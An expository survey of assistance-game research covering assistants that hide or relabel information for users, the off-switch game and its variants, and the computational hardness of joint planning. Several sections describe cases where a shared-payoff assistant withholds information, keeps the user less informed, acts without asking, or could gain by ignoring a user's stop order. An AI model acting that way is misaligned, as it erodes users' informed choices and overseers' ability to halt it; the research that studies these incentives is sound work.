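Two other conditions remove the need to interfere even at the level of single actions. One is that the assistant sees nothing that the human doesn't. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, which works half the time, and can switch on a log that shows whether the installation worked. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the user does nothing. With the log, the user runs it only when CUDA is installed, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5, so the optimal assistant switches the log on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, where earlier work by Lang and colleagues found that an assistant can gain by hiding error messages.

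The other condition is an unlimited channel from the assistant to the human. The assistant can then leave the list unchanged and report everything it has seen, and the human can work out what the old policy would have shown. This result assumes that messages take no time to read and that the human always understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect neither to hold reliably in practice, so they think interference will matter even when the assistant can send text.

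### Finding out what the human prefers

The assistant also has a motive to interfere when it needs to learn something from the human. Suppose a user must choose between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose a computer for another job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made an ordinary processor. The first choice is worth at most 1, and the second is worth 10 if the assistant gets the type right.

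If both computers on offer have ordinary processors, the user picks the favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the more important preference, which is the type of processor. If each preference is equally likely, the user gets 1 now and 5 on average later. But if the assistant relabels one of the computers as having graphics processors, the user's choice reveals the preferred type. The user then gets the favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, so the expected total rises from 6 to 10.5.

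The user and the assistant could get 10.5 without relabelling if the user chose the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors" and the second to mean the opposite. This plan is also optimal, but they would need to have agreed on the code, and the user would have to ignore the brands. Emmons and colleagues think a more plausible user acts *naively*, which means choosing whatever gives the best immediate reward when the choice affects nothing except what the assistant learns. In this game, every optimal plan with such a user involves interference, even at the level of policies.

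The assistant could also ask the user. With communication channels in both directions, there is always an optimal plan in which the user acts naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. The example is meant for an assistant with so many decisions to make that the user would soon tire of its questions. Even so, one question about the type of processor seems better than a false label, unless the burden of asking outweighs the benefit of getting the favourite brand.

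### Sparing the human a harder choice

An assistant may also interfere because the human makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann model*, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(*β* × its expected payoff). The higher *β* is, the more reliably they choose the best option. At any given *β*, they make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

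A user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4. The results below are for *β* = 1.

| What the user reads | Expected value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Expected payoff |
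|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, on average | | | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual leads to many more mistakes when the difference is small, and this outweighs the slightly better choices it leads to when the difference is large. Since the manual contains everything in the summary, giving the summary instead counts as interference. Neither player has private information here, so the assistant isn't trying to tell the user anything or learn anything.

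A less reliable user may need the manual more. With *β* = 0.1, the manual has an expected payoff of 2.60 and the summary 2.39. Such a user is nearly guessing, so even a slightly better guess helps when 7 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues proved that a sufficiently unreliable user never does worse, on average, with more information.

These results depend heavily on the Boltzmann model. The researchers suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation includes neither the manual's length nor the time it takes to read. The summary does better only because people in the model often choose wrongly when they know a choice matters little, even if they have just read which option is better.

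### Choosing between five products

To see how these motives interact, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first scores. The assistant sees some or all of the second scores and can hide products from the human. The human then chooses from the rest by the Boltzmann model, using only the first scores. By hiding a product with a poor second score, the assistant gives the human useful information, but that product may have an excellent first score.

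The researchers ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting. When the assistant saw no second scores, each extra hidden product lowered the payoff. The more second scores it saw, the more it gained from hiding products. When it saw two of them and the human chose almost at random (*β* = 0.01), it did best to hide four of the five products, in effect choosing for the human. With a more reliable human, hiding too many destroyed more information than it conveyed.

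A few extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. In the table, the assistant hides the products with the lowest second scores, or any products if it sees no scores. A "reliable" human always picks the product with the highest first score among those still on display.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees all second scores, reliable human | Assistant sees all second scores, random human | Assistant sees none, reliable human |
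|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the human is reliable, an assistant that sees everything should hide two or three products. If it could instead tell the human all the second scores, the expected payoff would be 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half the gain that telling the human would bring. These results come from one invented game, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

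### Why they don't call it deception

Emmons and colleagues chose the word "interference" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs. For example, things the human thinks are 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Interference can leave the human less certain, but it doesn't make the human's probabilities wrong. The human doesn't need to know the exact policy. It's enough to have calibrated beliefs about which policy the assistant is following, or to know how the policy started and how the assistant updates it.

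This holds even for the relabelled computers. If half the time the user really is choosing between the two types of computer, the labels are right in those cases and make no difference on average in the others. A user who knows about the relabelling therefore has no reason to ignore them. A user who doesn't know about it will believe something false, and most people would call that deception, whatever the assistant's motive.

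Real users rarely know an assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues note that assistants already search the web and return only summaries, and they expect people to see less and less of what such systems do. A user who gets a shortened list can't tell from the list alone whether the assistant removed items because they wouldn't work or to keep the user from finding them. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

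## When does a perfectly aligned assistant defer to its principal?

An assistant can remove items from a list and leave the choice to its principal, or it can act without giving the principal a choice. An assistant *defers* when it waits and lets the principal decide whether an action goes ahead. If it shares the principal's payoff exactly, it will defer only when that makes the payoff higher, which depends on what each of them knows and how well the principal decides.

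### The off-switch game

An AI system may have a reason to stop people from switching it off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem as a common-payoff game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to both of them. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

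- It can act at once, without consulting the human. The payoff is *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can wait. The human then either lets it act, for a payoff of *U*, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human lets the robot act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting has an expected payoff of E[max(*U*, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, it can act immediately, with an expected payoff of E[*U*], or switch itself off, with a payoff of 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

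Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to rearrange a user's diary. It estimates that the change is 80 per cent likely to be worth 10 and 20 per cent likely to be worth −20. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for the user's approval has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the user will stop the change if it is bad. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the user prevents.

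The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the user will like the change, waiting gains only 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about what people want. They also found that a robot that was less sure than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

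### When the human makes mistakes

The argument for waiting depends on the human's decision being a good guide to *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because whether the toddler pressed it would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any pattern of mistakes. It is

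P(good) × P(human allows it, if good) × *G* − P(bad) × P(human allows it, if bad) × *L*,

where *G* is the average gain from the action when it is good and *L* is the average loss when it is bad. Acting at once is worth P(good) × *G* − P(bad) × *L*. If acting has a positive expected payoff, the assistant should therefore wait only if the bad actions that the human would rightly stop outweigh the good ones that the human would wrongly stop.

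In the diary example, suppose the user makes the right decision with probability *r*, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 12*r* − 4, which is more than 4 only if *r* is more than two-thirds. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the change is good, waiting is better only if *r* is more than about 90 per cent. An assistant that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the user might make a mistake.

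Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a similar balance for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is then

*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*,

where *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, and *c* is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of the human's decision depending on *U*.

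Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as someone trying to minimize the payoff. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that version never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human first compares options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates the human's tastes from the answers. The human makes mistakes mainly when options have similar value. They too find that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's payoff. Their objection doesn't affect the formula above, because with only two choices, a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

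### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant each make a private observation about the state. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits, as before.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of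 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting the code run, so they stop it. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they let it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code runs only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other plan.

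| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant never waits | 0.5 |
| The assistant always waits | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code at once and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| Both know the version and the type of code | 2 |

Although the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what the user wants, the assistant should sometimes go ahead without asking. When the code is legacy, the user's decision is worse than no decision, because the user stops the code on the version where it works and allows it on the version where it doesn't.

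Garber and colleagues count disabling the off switch and not asking as the same action. Running harmless code without asking seems much less alarming than resisting a user who has said stop, but the example can also give the assistant a reason to resist. Suppose the assistant has legacy code and waits, and the user presses the off switch. The assistant can then infer that the user has version 1.0, where the code is worth 3. If it could still run the code, it would gain by ignoring the order.

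### Two cases with a simple answer

Garber and colleagues proved that when the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always defers to the human, and that when the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is one in which it never does. This is because the better-informed side can carry out any joint plan alone, by working out or imitating what the other would have done.

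Neither side has to know everything about the state. A user who can't tell whether some code will work should still decide if the assistant knows no more about it. The original off-switch game is one such case because the human knows *U* and the assistant has no private information.

Communication can create either case. The assistant can always wait if it can tell the user everything it has observed, and it never needs to wait if the user can tell it everything. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that tells the user one word, "legacy" or "modern", can wait every time and reach the full payoff of 2.

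### How better information can reduce waiting

Garber and colleagues found cases where, contrary to intuition, an assistant waits less often when the human knows more, and others where it waits less often when the assistant itself knows less.

In the first, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types. Again, the user knows the version and the assistant knows the type.

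| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the user can see only the first digit of the version number. A user who sees a 1 stops the code because they expect to lose by running it, while a user who sees a 2 lets it run. The assistant should always wait, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code at once and wait only with type B. The user stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two versions. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now waits half as often.

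This is because the user's decisions have become better for type B and worse for type A. A user who saw only the first digit stopped type A code on both 1.0 and 1.1, which lost 1 on the first and avoided a loss of 2 on the second. A user who sees the whole number allows the code on version 1.1, which is right for type B but loses 2 for type A. With type A, waiting now changes the outcome only on version 1.0, where the user stops code that would have helped. If the assistant waited anyway, the expected payoff would be 7/6, still better than before but less than 4/3.

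In the second example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. For those three levels, the assistant's help is worth 2, 3 and 4 to a novice, and −4, −1 and 2 to an expert. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart should act at once if there are many bugs and wait otherwise, which gives the best possible payoff of 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" should act at once in both cases, because even an expert gains from its help on average across the two. This less informed assistant waits less often, only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

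A larger vocabulary can have the same effect. In a simplified version of an example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant sees which of three kinds of request it has, the user sees which of four situations they are in, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
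| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't send messages, it should always wait, and the user should allow the action only in situation 4, for an expected payoff of 2.5. With two words, it should use one for kind 1 and the other for kind 2, and act on kind 3 without waiting, which raises the expected payoff to 3.29. With three words, it can go back to always waiting, for an expected payoff of 3.46. (The published example uses 1 where this one uses 1.5, so with two words, a plan in which the assistant always waits ties for best. Using 1.5 breaks the tie.) If kinds 1 and 2 are rare but have higher stakes, adding a second word can take the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

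Taking away the user's ability to send messages can make the assistant wait less often, even though an assistant never needs to wait if the user can tell it everything. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant waits 40 per cent of the time when the user can send one of two messages, and 20 per cent of the time when the user can send none.

### Waiting as a signal

When an assistant waits in some cases and not in others, the human can learn something from its waiting. In the file-deletion example, a user whose assistant waits can infer that the code is modern. This doesn't change what the user does in that example, since a user with version 1.0 would stop the code anyway.

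In other games, it matters whether the user treats the assistant's waiting as a signal. Suppose an assistant can arrange for the user to share a car with a colleague. Sharing is worth 2 if they work different shifts and −1 if they work the same one. The user knows their own shift, the assistant knows the colleague's, and each is equally likely to be day or night. The assistant can arrange the car at once if the colleague works days, and wait for the user's agreement if the colleague works nights. A user who understands that waiting means the colleague works nights will agree only if they work days, and the expected payoff is 3/4. A user who ignores the signal sees that sharing is worth 1/2 on average and always agrees, so the expected payoff is only 1/2. The payoffs come from an example in Garber and colleagues' appendix.

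Garber and colleagues think it may be more realistic to assume that the user ignores the signal in the assistant's decision to wait, because people in experiments often fail to think through what others' choices reveal. Even with such a user, an assistant can wait less when the user learns more. In the examples with three versions and with bugs, the user's best decisions are the same whether or not they take the waiting into account.

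Giving the user better information can also lower the payoff if the user ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and two equally likely types of code, A and B, and only the assistant sees the type. Either type is worth 1 in the first situation and −4 in the third. In the second, type A is worth 2 and type B is worth −3. A user who can recognize only the third situation will allow the code in the other two, where it is worth 1/4 on average. The assistant can then wait for the user's decision with type A and switch itself off with type B, for an expected payoff of 1/2. A user who can tell all three situations apart will also stop the code in the second, where it is worth −1/2 on average, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. The assistant would therefore have a reason to keep the user less informed, which is a form of the interference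 that Emmons and colleagues studied.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for asking. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see the readings. The shelf has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound. Fetching the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who learns nothing from the robot's question will therefore let it go ahead. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even when it knows the shelf will collapse.

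If the operator takes the question as a warning, the robot should ask whenever the shelf is unsound. The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator would want to stop the retrieval, so the expected gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The example is somewhat artificial because this robot can only go ahead or ask, whereas the robot in the off-switch game could also call the job off itself.

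### What it costs to insist on waiting

Designers might want an assistant that always waits, even when waiting lowers the payoff. The table shows how much lower the payoff would be in three of the examples, if the human responds as well as possible.

| Example | Best plan | Best plan in which the assistant always waits |
|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 1.75 | 1 |
| Three versions, user sees the whole number | 1.33 | 1.17 |
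| Fixing bugs, assistant sees all three levels | 1.83 | 1.5 |

Accepting these losses makes sense only if the payoff leaves out something the human cares about, and Garber and colleagues point out that it may. A payoff function may describe what a person acts to maximize and still omit some of what they want. An assistant that acts at once whenever doing so raises the payoff gives the human no chance to notice the omission. Maximizing the shared payoff and preserving deference are therefore different aims, and a designer may have to trade one against the other.

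*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats deference as a requirement in its own right. It models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the assistant should neither block nor cause its own shutdown and should do its job well the rest of the time. An assistant that followed the best plan for deleting files would violate these requirements, at least if running legacy code without asking means disabling the off switch.

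Better communication can remove the conflict. When the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has, it can always wait without lowering their shared payoff. But the example with three kinds of request shows that somewhat better communication may make the assistant wait less, so designers can't assume every improvement helps.

### Costly questions and repeated decisions

Garber and colleagues assume that asking is free, that the game lasts one round and that both players know its rules. They cite Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave's finding that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on the first assumption. In the diary example, waiting gains 4 when the assistant is 80 per cent sure, so it should act without asking if a question would take up more than 4 worth of the user's time and attention. When it is 99 per cent sure, that threshold falls to 0.2.

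*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) allows for many rounds and for payoffs that fall when the agent asks or the human checks. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human decides whether to check. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati trained two language models to play these roles in tasks such as granting access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and check mainly at risky steps, which reduced safety violations. Since a model played the human, the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

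Repetition can also teach a human to take questions seriously. Tong's operator may learn from accidents that the shelves are unsafe. Or the robot can ask even though the operator will ignore the question this time, so that the operator will be more cautious in the next round. Asking lowers the current payoff by 100. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Then asking every time is better than never asking if the robot thinks there is at least about a 13 per cent chance that the operator would want to stop the retrieval.

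Having more time may also weaken the incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* another way, it might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

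## How hard is it to compute or learn the best joint plan?

A perfectly aligned assistant can follow the best joint plan only if somebody has worked out what it is. This took a few lines of arithmetic in the off-switch examples, but in larger problems it can be more than any computer can do, even when everyone agrees on the goal.

### Why separate information makes planning hard

Suppose the doctor's blood test and the assistant's swab each have ten possible results. Someone who saw both results could pick the best of four treatments for each of the 100 possible pairs separately, which takes 400 calculations. The doctor sees only the blood result, so she needs a medicine that does well on average across all ten swab results. How well it does depends on which diet the assistant prepares for each swab result. The assistant's best diet likewise depends on which medicine the doctor gives for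 each blood result, so they can't settle their choices one at a time.

If the assistant's rule is fixed, the doctor's best response is easy to find. So we can find the best joint plan by pairing each of the assistant's 1,024 rules with the doctor's best response and comparing the pairs. But each additional possible swab result doubles the number of rules. With 100 possible results, a computer that checked a billion rules a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

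There may be no much faster method, as a game with a map suggests. Two players in separate rooms each hear the name of a country and reply with one of three colours. If they hear the same country, they must name the same colour, and if they hear neighbouring countries, they must name different ones. To be sure of winning, they need to colour the whole map in advance so that no neighbours match. With two colours this would be easy, because the colour of one country settles its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours' colours, and so on. With three colours most steps leave a choice, and a bad choice may lead to a clash only much later.

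Map colouring belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it. An *NP-complete* problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

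In the early 1980s, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied whether two agents who can't communicate can always reach compatible decisions, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*. Determining this is easy if each agent has two options, but NP-complete if one has three or more. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) showed in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the best joint plan for a static team is NP-hard even with two members, two actions each, and costs of only 0 or 1. So with two actions each, it is easy to check whether a perfect plan exists, but hard to find the best plan when none is perfect.

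This difficulty does not arise in Radner's case of quadratic payoffs and normal distributions, because there a person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. Tsitsiklis and Athans note that, in general, no simple test shows whether a person-by-person optimum is the best plan.

Independent errors can also make the problem easy. Tsitsiklis and Athans consider two sensors that each send a single yes or no to a centre, which must decide between two hypotheses. If the sensors' errors are independent, each should use a cut-off, saying yes whenever the evidence is strong enough. The same is true of the doctor and the assistant, whose tests have independent errors. If each test has ten possible results, using cut-offs leaves 20 rules per person and 400 joint plans to compare, instead of more than a million. If the sensors' errors are related, the problem is NP-complete, even when somebody who saw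 both readings would know the answer for certain.

Communication can reduce planning as well as improve decisions. If the first player in the map game can telephone the second with the country and the chosen colour, they don't need to colour the map in advance, because the second player can pick a colour that fits. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest allowing some messages that aren't strictly necessary, because they may greatly reduce the computation needed beforehand.

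### When the team acts more than once

Planning is harder still when the team acts repeatedly and its actions change the situation. In a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, each member gets a private observation at every step and then acts. The actions affect the next state, and everyone receives the same reward. Each member needs a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of observations. If each observation is a yes or no, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps.

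Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this problem is *NEXP-complete* for two or more members. NEXP is like NP, but writing down and checking a solution may take exponential time, which can double with each small addition to the problem. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, and mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve them. This is widely believed but not proved for NP-hard problems in general.

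The table shows how the difficulty changes with what the decision makers can see. It covers problems that last for fewer steps than there are states.

| Who decides | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The exact state | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller | Partial information | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more members | Different information | NEXP-complete |

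PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are no harder than NEXP problems and are probably easier.

The proof uses a game similar to the map game but much larger. Each player learns a position on a square grid, one binary digit at a time, and then names a tile to put there. Certain tiles can't be next to each other. The players are sure to avoid a penalty only if both answer from the same complete and correct tiling. Since 20 digits can specify more than a million positions, a short description of the game can define an enormous puzzle. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is just as hard when the two players' observations together reveal the exact state. Planning is still hard in that case because neither player knows the full state alone.

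According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, making every observation public turns the problem back into one for a single controller. Adding a communication channel may not be enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified several easier kinds of team problem, some solvable in polynomial time, and found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any of them.

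Some teams' problems may be easier than the worst-case results suggest. Tsitsiklis and Athans accept that average performance may matter more in practice, but it is difficult to analyse. They recommend looking for good approximations and easier special cases. The same advice applies to Witsenhausen's two-controller problem, since its discrete version is NP-complete (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986, *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*).

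### Planning from what everybody knows

In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis described a way to turn many team problems into a problem for one decision maker. It has four steps:

1. Divide what each member knows into a common part, which everyone knows, and a private part.
2. Imagine a coordinator who knows only the common part. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, which says what to do for each thing the member might know privately.
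3. The members follow their prescriptions.
4. The coordinator takes account of anything that has become common knowledge, and issues new prescriptions.

The team doesn't need a real coordinator. The prescriptions depend only on what everyone knows, so each member can work them out alone.

Suppose the doctor and the assistant treat the same patient every day for a month. The payoffs each day are the original ones, and the illness doesn't change. Every morning each of them runs a new test with two possible results, and every evening they compare results. After the test on day 30, the doctor has seen 58 shared results and one new private one. A complete rule for that day would have to cover more than 500 million billion possible histories.

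The coordinator can replace the shared results with one number, the probability of illness A given those results. Each day, the coordinator then chooses among the original sixteen joint plans. With these payoffs, the best plan is always for both to treat the illness that the shared results make more likely, and to ignore the morning's results until they have compared them. The expected payoff is 7.6 on the first day and 8.86 on the second.

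The method works best when little information stays private for long. With ten possible private results and two actions, the coordinator has 1,024 possible prescriptions for each member. If the members never share anything, the coordinator knows only the prior and has to choose the entire joint plan at the start, which is the original problem.

### How AssistanceZero plans

Assistance games are also team problems, so they can be just as hard to solve. For an assistant that helped build houses in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the human's rule first. They then had to find only the assistant's best response, which is a problem for one controller with partial information. The result may not be the best joint plan, because a different human rule paired with a different assistant might do better.

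Even the best response was hard to learn. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do very little. The best assistant trained with PPO built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which of ten block types belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The program then uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. It describes its guesses for all 1,100 locations with 11,000 probabilities, so it doesn't have to list the more than 10^400 possible houses. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house. After training, it did equally well without the simulations.

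The choice of human model also affected how good the assistant was. Models that simply maximized the reward built faster than real people, predicted their actions poorly, and produced the worst assistants. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. The 16 people in the final test rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the expert human and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate an expert human.

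### A guarantee of 63 per cent

AssistanceZero worked well in one game, but it is not guaranteed to come close to the best joint plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a guarantee for their repeated game, in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the goal. In the long run, their algorithms' average payoff is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best fixed joint plan's.

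The assistant's rule can be treated as a menu with one response for each human action. For example, suppose a user has two buttons and six equally likely needs, and each button makes the assistant install one package. Package A meets needs 1, 2 and 3, package B meets needs 4, 5 and 6, and package C meets needs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best menu is A and B, which meets all six needs. A designer who always adds the package that meets the most unmet needs would start with C, which meets four. Adding either A or B would then meet only one more, for a total of five.

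With *k* buttons, this step-by-step method can't do much worse. At each step, at least one of the *k* packages in the best menu would meet at least 1/*k* of the remaining shortfall relative to that menu. After *k* steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of what the best menu achieves, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent.

The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are more elaborate, but they too rely on each addition to a menu helping less as the menu grows. Probably no efficient method has a better guarantee. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that choosing packages with a guarantee above 1 − 1/*e* is NP-hard, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extended this result to learning in assistance games. Their proof assumes that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which most experts believe.

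Learning can also be slow. Halving the average shortfall from the guaranteed level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which rule to use. The guarantee also requires that earlier play doesn't influence what the human wants later, and that the human follows an algorithm too, which real users are unlikely to do.

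### Goals that one action can reveal

Some assistance games are easy to solve exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. If the human wants a wide shape, both new blocks go at the side. If the human wants a tall shape, one goes at the side and the other on top.

Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the human acts as if building alone. Somebody who wanted the tall shape could start with either block, so they would start at the side half the time. When the human puts a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape therefore rises only to

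0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot puts the next block on top, which is wrong if the human wants the wide shape. The human could not have prevented this, because starting on top would have been wrong too.

A human who thinks about how the robot will interpret each action would start on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. A robot that expects this knows the goal after one move. This code has no downside, because the blocks for the tall shape can go on in either order.

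Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if their method finds such a code, in which the human takes a different action for each goal without losing any reward. They proved that one round of this reasoning then gives the best joint plan. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

The human must have at least as many actions as there are goals, so the Minecraft game, with about 20,000 actions and far more possible houses, doesn't qualify. The human also has to use the code. Someone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side out of habit will lead the robot to infer that they want the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on the block example.

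### How much talk does agreement take?

The doctor and the assistant could also talk until they agree on how likely each illness is. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't hold different probabilities for the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge, but he didn't show how long they would have to talk to reach agreement.

Scott Aaronson answered this in 2005 for two honest people who reason perfectly and have a common prior. They want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by no more than *ε*, except with probability *δ*. The number of bits they need to exchange is at most a constant times

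1/(*δε*²).

The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. Whenever a message changes somebody's estimate, the expected square of the estimate rises by the expected square of the change. Since the square can never be more than 1, the expected number of large changes is limited. With *ε* and *δ* both 0.1, the formula gives 1,000, and dividing *ε* by ten multiplies the result by 100.

Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power could imitate such a conversation, but the time his method needs grows exponentially with 1/*ε*⁶, which is a million when *ε* is 0.1.

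Two people can agree without having shared everything useful. Suppose each tosses a coin in private and they want to know whether the results match. Both put the probability of a match at 50 per cent, so they already agree, but if either revealed their result, the other would know the answer.

In 2025 Aran Nayebi studied a more general problem in which *N* people or AI systems have to agree about *M* objectives and may start with different priors. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

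*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

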